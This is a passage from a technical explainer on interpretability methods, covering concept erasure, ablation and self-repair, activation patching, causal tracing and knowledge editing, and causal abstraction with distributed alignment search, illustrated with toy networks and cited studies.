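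In a small example, the first unit is positive when there is a hint and negative when there isn't. The second is +1 for hard questions and −1 for easy ones.

| Prompt | State | After removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hint, hard | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Hint, easy | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| No hint, easy | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| No hint, hard | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A probe on the first unit alone and a probe along (1, 1) are both right every time, but fitting selects the (1, 1) probe because its margin is 1.41 rather than 1. Removing its direction erases the information about difficulty for half the questions and leaves the hint readable in the other half. A model that used only the second unit could give different answers after this "hint erasure" even though it had never used the hint. Kumar and colleagues saw the same in experiments on four datasets. They began with classifiers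 that did not use the unwanted property, and after removal the classifiers either used it or were less accurate.

LEACE would leave the second unit intact here, because hard and easy questions are equally common with and without a hint. That protection is lost when the property being erased is correlated with the answer, as it must be if hints work. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that the erasure then either destroys the linear signal for the answer or leaves the property readable among runs with the same answer. Suppose the model answers C on 60% of hinted prompts and 30% of plain ones, and that after erasure the hint is unreadable among runs with the same answer. Any linear readout of the erased state then has the same average with or without a hint, s on C-runs and t on the rest. Its overall average is 0.6s + 0.4t on hinted prompts and 0.3s + 0.7t on plain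 ones. LEACE forces these to be equal, so s = t and the readout cannot tell C-runs from the others. He and colleagues worked with image models, and in all four that they tested on photographs of faces, LEACE left the property readable among runs with the same answer.

### When later layers make up for the loss

An erasure can also have little effect because the rest of the network compensates. Most of the evidence for this comes from ablation, in which researchers replace the whole output of a component, such as an attention layer or one of its heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each attention layer's direct contribution to the top token's score with how far the score fell when that layer was ablated. When they ablated a middle layer, changes in later layers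 made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Part of this compensation was a real backup, in which a later attention layer contributed more once the earlier one was disabled. This is pre-emption, as with Suzy and Billy's rocks, and the weak effect of disabling the earlier layer understates what it contributed. The rest came from late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top token's score and now lowered it less. If one component adds 1.0 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, deleting the first lowers the score by only 0.3. In that case the small drop correctly measures the component's net influence, which was 0.3 all along.

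Such corrections are common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer added, and reverses more when that layer added more.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated single attention heads in several models on general text. Compensation was widespread but incomplete on average, and it varied so much from token to token that it sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. An average like 70% is therefore a poor estimate for any one prompt. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that up to 30% of the compensation came from the rescaling step before the unembedding. This step divides the final state by its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division amplifies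 what is left.

Ablating a component while holding all later components at their original outputs separates its direct contribution from any compensation by those later components. If the score falls only when the later components are held fixed, at least one of them was compensating for the ablation.

### What to put in place of the missing value

Ablating a component requires a replacement value, and the choice of value can affect the result more than the choice of component. For example, a unit might have an activation of 4 on plain prompts and 6 on hinted ones.

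| Ablation | Replacement | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | zero | 0 |
| Mean | average over many prompts | 5 |
| Resample | value from a randomly chosen prompt | 4 or 6 |

Replacing a value with zero gives the later layers an input far outside the range they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing one head could raise the correct token's score, even where the head had been supporting that token, purely because of the rescaling step. Using the mean is milder, though the mean may be a value that no prompt produces. A resampled value is realistic by itself but may contradict the rest of the state, for instance by indicating that a hint is present when the other units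 do not.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from "spoofing", in which the replacement inserts false or incoherent information. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. On a task about completing sentences with the right name, this optimal ablation had 11% of the effect of zero ablation for the median component of GPT-2 small, 18% of the effect of resampling and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so most of the effect that the other three measured for a typical component on this task came from the replacement values rather than the deletion.

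Random controls don't rule out every false positive either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks. For most tasks, ablating these did more damage than ablating random components of the same kinds. But with one of their two selection methods, ablating the components chosen for other tasks lowered accuracy by nearly as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The components were mostly important across tasks, while sets of individual neurons were far more specific to their task.

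### Drawing a conclusion from an erasure

Suppose a researcher erases the hint from the planet question at the last token of the hint sentence, in a middle layer, and the score for C over B stays at +1.1. This supports only the narrow claim that the model did not need the linearly readable part of the hint at that layer and position. Attention may already have copied the hint to later positions. The researcher can make a broader claim if the score also stays the same after the hint is erased at all later positions and layers, and a nonlinear probe then fails to find it. It also helps to show that the same procedure changes the score on a question where the hint is known to affect the answer, because otherwise the erasure may be too weak.

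If the score falls to +0.3 instead, the directions that the researcher removed made a difference in this run. Attributing the fall to the hint requires further checks. Removing random directions should lower the score less, and so should erasing another readable property, such as the user's politeness. Restoring the hint information should bring the score back up. Even if these checks succeed, the model still answers C after the erasure, so the experiment has shown an influence but not a but-for cause. A fall below zero would mean that C depended on the erased information in that state. The run without the hint separately tests whether C depended on the user's sentence.

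## Swapping hidden states between two runs

Instead of removing information from a hidden state, activation patching replaces the state with one from a second run of the same model on a different prompt, so the new value is one that the model itself computed. For the planet question, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model with the hint and save its hidden states. The answer score for C over B is +1.1.
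2. Run the model without the hint. The score is −0.7.
3. Run the model without the hint again, but at one layer and one token position, replace the state with the one saved in step 1. The later layers then continue from there.

Suppose the third run gives a score of −0.1. Copying that single state raises the score by 0.6, a third of the hint's influence of 1.8, but the model still answers B.

A patch needs a matching position in both runs. The last position, where the model picks a letter, exists in both, but the hint's tokens have no counterpart in a prompt without the hint. To patch at those tokens, the researcher can replace the hint with a sentence of the same length, such as "I think the question is hard".

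Researchers usually repeat step 3 at every layer. At the last position, the results at both ends are predictable. Before the first layer, the state is only the vector for the last token, which both prompts share, so copying it changes nothing. After the last layer, the state fully determines the score, so copying it gives exactly +1.1. The rise in between shows at which layers the hint's effect reaches the last position.

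To compare questions, researchers put the patched score on a common scale. By convention, the clean run is the one that shows the behaviour of interest (here, oddly, the run with the hint), and the other is the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use this formula:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

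If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −2 and the patched score is 1, the patch restores (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 50% of the difference. It also flips the answer, because the score goes from negative to positive. If the clean score is 1, the corrupted score is −5 and the patched score is −2, recovery is again 50%, but the answer stays the same. Recovery therefore measures how much the patch influences the score, and checking whether the answer changed requires looking at the patched score.

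### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease. Aspirin is then a mediator of the drug's effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the internal parts of a language model as mediators between prompt and output. For the hint and one hidden state, the definitions are:

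- **Total effect:** the score with the hint minus the score without it. This is the hint's influence.
- **Indirect effect:** the score without the hint, but with this state copied from the hinted run, minus the score without the hint.
- **Direct effect:** the score with the hint, but with this state held at its value from the plain run, minus the score without the hint.

In the planet example, the total effect is 1.8 and the indirect effect is 0.6. If the hinted run with the plain state inserted gives +0.5, the direct effect is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. "Direct" means only that the effect bypasses the chosen state, though it may still pass through thousands of others.

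Medical researchers have to estimate these effects from groups because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. With a language model, researchers can run every combination on the same prompt. Vig and colleagues used the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a 3.1% probability of coming next and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had with "man".

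Vig and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads, using sentences in which they swapped "she" and "he". In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is not linear.

### AND, OR and overdetermined answers

Patching can go in either direction. Denoising copies a clean state into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the behaviour, while noising copies a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether it breaks it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two are not symmetric and uses AND and OR gates to show why.

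The toy network from earlier is an OR gate. Unit a records the hint, unit b records the model's own preference for C, and the model answers C if either is 1. It becomes an AND gate if the model answers C only when both are 1, as if it accepted hints only for answers it already favoured. Both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Gate | Restore a or b alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt a or b alone in the clean run |
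|---|---|---|
| OR | answer changes from B to C | answer stays C |
| AND | answer stays B | answer changes from C to B |

Restoring finds each unit in the OR gate but neither in the AND gate, and corrupting does the reverse. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a unit is not involved. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains patching to non-experts, says that if restoring a state changes nothing, the relevant information was elsewhere. That would be wrong about both units in the AND gate.

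The OR gate with both units on is the overdetermined case. Corrupting one unit applies the but-for test, which neither unit passes. Restoring one unit tests whether it is enough to produce the output when the other is off, much like the older versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. A researcher who suspects overdetermination should therefore restore units as well as corrupt them.

The answer score can sometimes change even when the answer letter doesn't. In the toy network, corrupting unit a still lowers the score by 1, because the network adds a and b before it applies its threshold. But if a real model applies such a threshold in a middle layer, later layers may receive the same signal whether one unit is on or both are, in which case the score doesn't change either.

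The corrupted run also has to lack both factors. If the researcher only deletes the hint, b is 1 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing and the researcher cannot use patching to show that the model's own preference was enough to produce the answer. To find b, the researcher needs a second prompt that contains no hint and on which the model prefers B.

Restoring a late component also restores the effects of earlier components that feed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone recovers the prediction, because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

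### When the effects do not add up

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out exactly how the two directions differ:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. It is the score when both the component and the rest are clean, minus the score when only the component is clean, minus the score when only the rest is clean, plus the score when neither is. If answer C scores 1 and answer B scores 0, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for either unit of the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for either unit of the AND gate. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect, the indirect effect and this interaction.

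In GPT-2 small, restoring an attention head and corrupting it can have effects of very different sizes. The test used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", and corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring one head in layer 9 raised the score for the right name by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting that head lowered the score by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect among the heads. Several heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when restored but a clear effect when corrupted.

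The size of the problem depends on the pair of prompts. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, restoring and corrupting ranked the heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). With the unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved that the interaction is small when the two runs are close together or the later layers respond almost linearly between them. This explains why Vig and colleagues, who swapped a single pronoun, found nearly additive effects.

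Recovery scores for different heads therefore don't have to add up to 100%. In a similar experiment, Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, restored the same layer-9 head and recovered 102% of the difference, although other heads also had positive recovery. Vaidvanathan and colleagues lowered the score by 4.75 when they corrupted the 26 heads known to perform the task, but only by 3.68 when they corrupted all 144. With those 26 heads disabled, the others pushed the model towards the wrong name.

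A negative interaction might suggest that another component serves as a backup, but it doesn't identify which one. Four heads that earlier work had labelled as backups had negative interactions, but disabling the main heads they supposedly back up barely changed the effects of three of them.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used to look for where a model recalls facts. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors of the words "The Space Needle" in the corrupted run. They then restored one hidden state at a time from the clean run and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

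Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, the one at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

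Zhang and Nanda restored feed-forward outputs in the same model, but instead of adding noise, they swapped in a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They found that the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

They suspected that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. On the task with John and Mary, the heads that copy the right name normally gave it 58% of their attention. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring certain earlier heads then recovered only 49% of the score difference, while the same patch recovered all of it when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence. The two methods also differ in what they can detect. Noise removes almost everything about the subject, but swapping in the Colosseum keeps what the two landmarks share, such as being a famous building in a European capital, so patching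 between them can't detect that shared information.

Meng and colleagues traced feed-forward outputs by restoring several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers, so the layers interact. A peak from such a window is evidence about the group of layers, not about its middle layer.

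### Choosing a score

Researchers in 2023 and 2024 recommended using ordinary sentences as corrupted prompts and measuring the answer's score rather than its probability. Probability can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Probability also exaggerates effects near a threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

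The answer score can also mislead, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. A patch that only damages the model can make it give the two answers equal scores. In the earlier example, this would move the answer score from −2 to 0 and count as 33% recovery, although the patch had restored nothing. Checking each answer's score separately reveals the damage.

With four options, the difference between two scores can also miss a rise in a third. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) therefore checks whether the patch gives the correct option the highest score, and measures how far that option's score rises relative to the average of all four. A hint experiment needs both measures.

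### Does the traced layer matter for editing?

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the model's weights. Their method, ROME, treats a matrix in one feed-forward block as a table that returns facts about a subject. It edits the table so that, for example, the entry for the Space Needle gives its location as Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores facts.

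*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing finds a strong effect. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

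These figures alone are weaker evidence against tracing than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing the right answer from a noised prompt like the one used in tracing. Across all their editing tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so there was much more variation for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained.

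Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a run carries factual information, while editing depends on where a change can override that information. The two places may differ, so Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is wrong. An edit at one layer might override what several others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. Tracing did help to identify a good token position, since editing at the subject's last token works better on average than editing elsewhere.

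Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then edited those heads to try to make its answers more truthful. With a standard steering method, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the effect of fine-tuning the model. An edit can evidently succeed at a place with no special role in the behaviour, so the weak correlation that Hase and colleagues found is better evidence about editing than about tracing.

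Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that tracing favours components that extract the answer over those that look up the fact, which makes edits based on it less robust. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing across layers in two models that fill in masked words, and found a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. Because this correlation is across layers, even 0.98 doesn't show that tracing can pick the best layer for an individual fact. The traced layer may not even be stable for a single fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

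An optimised edit that makes the model answer B is therefore poor evidence that the hint acted through the edited state. A patch is better evidence because the researcher takes the inserted vector from a real run instead of designing it. However, the patch mixes states from two runs, and ordinary prompts may never produce that mixture.

### The second prompt sets the question

Patching can only detect states that differ between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the states that distinguish the landmarks, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that represent the language. Neither experiment would find a component that responds the same way to both of its prompts, even if that component were important to the answer.

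The planet question offers a similar choice:

| In place of "I think the answer is C" | What differs from the hinted prompt |
|---|---|
| no sentence | the extra sentence and everything in it |
| "I think the question is hard" | whether the user recommends an option, and the mention of C |
| "I think the answer is D" | which option the user recommends |
| "I doubt the answer is C" | whether the user favours or doubts C |

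A high recovery with the first pair might come from the recommendation or from the letter C appearing near the end of the prompt. The last pair keeps the letter and changes only the user's attitude to it, so the mention of C alone could not explain a high recovery there.

Even with a well-chosen pair of prompts, swapping a whole state doesn't show which information in it changed the answer. Suppose a researcher copies a state from the prompt that recommends D into the one that recommends C, and the answer changes to D. The state might have carried the user's recommendation, the letter D, the planet Neptune or the model's own decision to answer D. All four differ between the runs, and copying the whole state moves them together. Listing the planets in a different order in the second prompt would separate the letter from the planet, but not the recommendation from the decision.

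Patching a whole hidden state shows where information about the difference between two prompts passes through the model, but not which property of the prompts the state represents. If the properties occupy different parts of the state, a researcher can try to separate them by copying only one part, such as the state's component along a learned direction.

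## Finding the part of a state that carries a variable

Suppose a researcher claims that one part of the hidden state in the planet question carries the letter the user recommended, and that the model uses this part to choose its answer. A probe can test the first half of the claim. To test the second half, the researcher runs the prompt that recommends C and replaces only that part of the state with its value from a prompt that recommends D. If the claim is right, the model should now treat D as the user's suggestion. After the swap, a probe for the recommended letter should output D, and a probe for anything else, such as the model's own preference, should give the same output as before.

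### Swapping one part of a state

Let the columns of a matrix P be directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. PPᵀh is then the part of a state h that lies along those directions, and the swap is

h_new = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base)

This replaces the base run's value for that part with the source run's. With one column, it swaps the state's component along one direction, and with as many columns as the state has numbers, it becomes whole-state patching.

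A toy network receives three numbers, x, y and z, and answers yes if x + y is greater than z. At one layer, its state has two units, which hold x + y + z and x + y − z, and the network answers yes if the second unit is positive. For the base input (2, 3, 7), the state is (12, −2) and the answer is no. For the source input (6, 3, 1), the state is (10, 8) and the answer is yes.

The direction (1, 1)/√2 encodes the sum x + y, which neither unit encodes alone. The two states differ by (−2, 10), and the part of this difference along (1, 1)/√2 is (4, 4). Adding that part gives the new state (16, 2), which is the state for a sum of 9 and a z of 7. The network now answers yes, as it should if the swap replaced the sum and left z alone.

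### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the general theory behind this test. It requires a high-level algorithm and a map that translates parts of the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. If we intervene on a part of the network and translate the result, we must get the same outcome as if we had set the matching variable and run the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with two pairs of objects. The task is to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The algorithm first decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the paper's hand-built network, x₁ and x₂ represent the objects in the first pair. One unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs 0 instead of a negative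 number. The two outputs are equal only when the first pair matches, so the map from the network to the algorithm translates "these units are equal" into "the first pair matches".

A trained network rarely matches the algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. In the toy network, the algorithm computes S = x + y and checks whether S is greater than z. After a swap of S, the network should answer yes if the source's sum is greater than the base's z.

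| Base: x + y, z | Source: x + y, z | Algorithm predicts | Swap along (1, 1) | Swap first unit | Swap whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 | 9, 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5, 7 | 6, 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| 8, 4 | 3, 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 8, 4 | 2, 9 | no | no | yes | no |
| **IIA** | | | **100%** | **25%** | **50%** |

We can't distinguish the right direction from the whole state using the first row alone, because both give yes. The test's usefulness also depends on which pairs are chosen. If the algorithm predicts no change in 90% of them, an intervention that does nothing will score 90%, so it helps to also report the score without any swap.

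IIA can also distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. For example, a second algorithm computes W = z − y first and then checks whether x is greater than W. This is correct on every input, but the toy network doesn't work that way at this layer. The inputs (2, 3, 7) and (5, 0, 7) produce the same state, (12, −2). If a swap sets W to 3, the second algorithm predicts no for the first input and yes for the second, but no single edit to identical states can produce both answers.

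Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. A successful swap is evidence of use, because changing the part changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. The swap also deliberately creates a misrepresentation. In the example above, the state indicates a sum of 9 when the input's numbers add up to 5, and the network answers as if the sum were 9.

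This supports premise 3 more strongly than a probe's accuracy does, and it is more specific evidence than an erasure that only damages the answer. But IIA is an average over answers, so it doesn't show what happened in a single run and can miss changes in the answer score.

### Learning which part to swap

In a real model, nobody knows the right directions in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of directions, then collects many pairs of inputs, each with the answer the algorithm predicts after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts P to make the network give those answers as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed, and the researcher measures IIA on new pairs.

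DAS and a probe can both learn a direction, but a probe learns it from labels for the variable, while DAS learns it from the model's answers after a swap. In the earlier two-unit example, the best probe relied almost entirely on a unit that the model didn't use, so a swap along the probe's direction would barely change the answer score. DAS would give more weight to the other unit because only that unit affects the answer.

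Directions matter because trained networks rarely represent each variable in separate units. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained on the two-pair task found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. Rotating the space of a hidden layer was enough to reveal those variables.

For the planet question, the hard part would be writing down the algorithm. "Answer with the recommended letter" would fit poorly, because even the most susceptible model in *Lie to Me* switched its answer on fewer than half of the questions. A better candidate has three variables: the recommended letter, the model's own choice, and whether the recommendation overrides that choice. Another problem is that DAS learns from answers, so it can select any directions that produce the right ones, including directions that work through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

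### When the map can be any function

DAS rotates the state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, and any reversible function could take its place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. If the map can be any reversible function at each layer, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that meets five assumptions:

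1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states, at every layer.
3. At every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The toy network violates the second assumption because (2, 3, 7) and (5, 0, 7) share a state, which is why the algorithm with z − y could not fit. Shared states are less likely to rule out an algorithm in a large model. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely meet this assumption.

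The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Because different inputs never share a state, each state identifies its input. The network can reach only countably many states, and there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can set every coordinate to a number unique to the state. Any one coordinate is then enough to work out any variable of the algorithm.

Swapping a coordinate between two runs creates a combination of codes that either occurs in ordinary runs and already gives the right answer, or is new. The map can translate a new combination back into any unused state, and by the third assumption there are always states that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map is in effect a very large lookup table that already contains the right answer for each combination.

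Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit in which this happens. It computes whether the first pair of objects matches, but it computes the final answer directly from all four objects, with no separate step for the second pair. A map can still recover whether the second pair matches by comparing the first result with the final answer. But changing this supposed variable while keeping the first result fixed just overwrites the final answer.

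Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such a map can be learned from data, since a proof that one exists doesn't show this. They used a reversible neural network as the map and applied it to a small three-layer network trained on the two-pair task. With linear maps, IIA for two of the candidate algorithms dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. The drop disappeared when they used the non-linear map.

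They then aligned one of the algorithms with a network with random weights, and the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%. Guessing between the task's two possible answers would give about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network doesn't solve the task. On the earlier task with two names, such as John and Mary, the alignment was perfect for randomly initialised Pythia language models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. It also worked, but less accurately, on trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

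A flexible map can therefore produce high IIA by itself, much as a large probe can memorise its labels. In both cases, a network with random weights is a useful control.

### Linear maps and what they assume

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the lookup table. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map gave almost perfect IIA throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, as one would hope if the method measures the model.

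But this restriction assumes that models store variables in linear subspaces, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. If a model stored the user's recommendation in some other form, a linear search would fail and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model did not use it. The researcher must therefore choose between missing such variables and finding every variable everywhere, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear maps but say that they cannot formally justify this preference. Their linear maps also sometimes scored a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may supply part of the solution.

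The assumption can fail in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which can store a symbol's position in the size of a vector and its identity in the direction. No linear subspace captures that encoding. Language models place the days of the week around a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, so a P with two columns can swap it. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model demonstrably uses in a non-linear form.

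Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They hold that a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, but only in a minimal sense, and that most such alignments explain very little. In their view, a good explanation should also predict what the network does on inputs not used to find the map. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map had low IIA on names absent from its training data. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

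Generalisation seems a better test than linearity because it can also rule out a bad linear map, and it doesn't rule out a good non-linear one. For the planet question, a researcher could fit P on prompts containing "I think the answer is" and measure IIA on prompts containing "A reliable expert suggests the answer is".

Even a successful linear map identifies only a subspace. Rotating the columns of P within the subspace they span leaves PPᵀ unchanged, so every swap gives the same result and the individual columns have no meaning. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved a more general result in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*. If each variable corresponds to a block of coordinates, any reversible change within blocks, followed by a reordering of coordinates, preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks, provided that the researcher updates the map to match.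 All other changes break at least one of these abstractions.

Their simplest example of a harmful change of coordinates has two binary units and replaces the first with the exclusive or (XOR) of both, which is 1 when they differ. Setting the original first unit to 0 then means copying the second unit into the first, so an edit to one variable now depends on the value of another. Two researchers who learn different directions may still agree about the model if those directions span the same subspace.

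### Many explanations of one network

A perfect score still doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to search exhaustively. They searched for circuits, which are subsets of the units and connections that run from input to output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. On average, the units in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways.

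They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under intervention. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

Redundancy partly explains the number of circuits found. The circuit test checks whether a subset is sufficient by itself, and an overdetermined network can have several sufficient subsets, just as either unit of an OR gate is enough. But redundancy alone doesn't explain how two different algorithms can both pass every swap. Apart from the noise added in training, XOR has only four inputs, which provide little evidence for distinguishing between explanations. Consistent with this, training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations, up to about four gates.

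The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. Nobody can run such a search on a language model, so we don't know how far these results apply to language models. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits.

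Whether this matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to control the answer can use any explanation that predicts the effects of edits. Someone who claims that the model answered C because of one particular state needs to rule out rival explanations, or at least report which other algorithms and locations they tried.

Some of the ambiguity comes from the level of detail. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) argue that an interpretation only makes sense relative to a chosen level of abstraction, meaning a fixed set of variables. They prove that without one, any two models with the same outputs on a task count as equivalent. At the coarsest level, both models have the same one-step algorithm, which takes the input and gives the output. At a finer level, one can build a larger model that runs both side by side and averages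 their outputs, and each original model is a valid abstraction of it. Halpern's modified definition has a similar problem, since its verdict on the lightning changed with the variables listed.

Sun and Toneva therefore compare whole families of models that implement each algorithm. They count two algorithms as close if they cannot distinguish the families by the similarity between hidden states. They tested this on 600 small transformers built to check whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. The transformers use six known algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count its elements. The average closeness score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier findings that the families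 use different circuits, but models in one family also share training data and design, which could make their states similar.

### How benchmarks score the methods

Researchers have built shared tests for methods meant to locate variables. CausalGym tests these methods on linguistic tasks, and RAVEL tests whether they can separate an entity's attributes. Sutter and colleagues note that CausalGym applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal methods, and that such methods can score above chance even on models with random weights.

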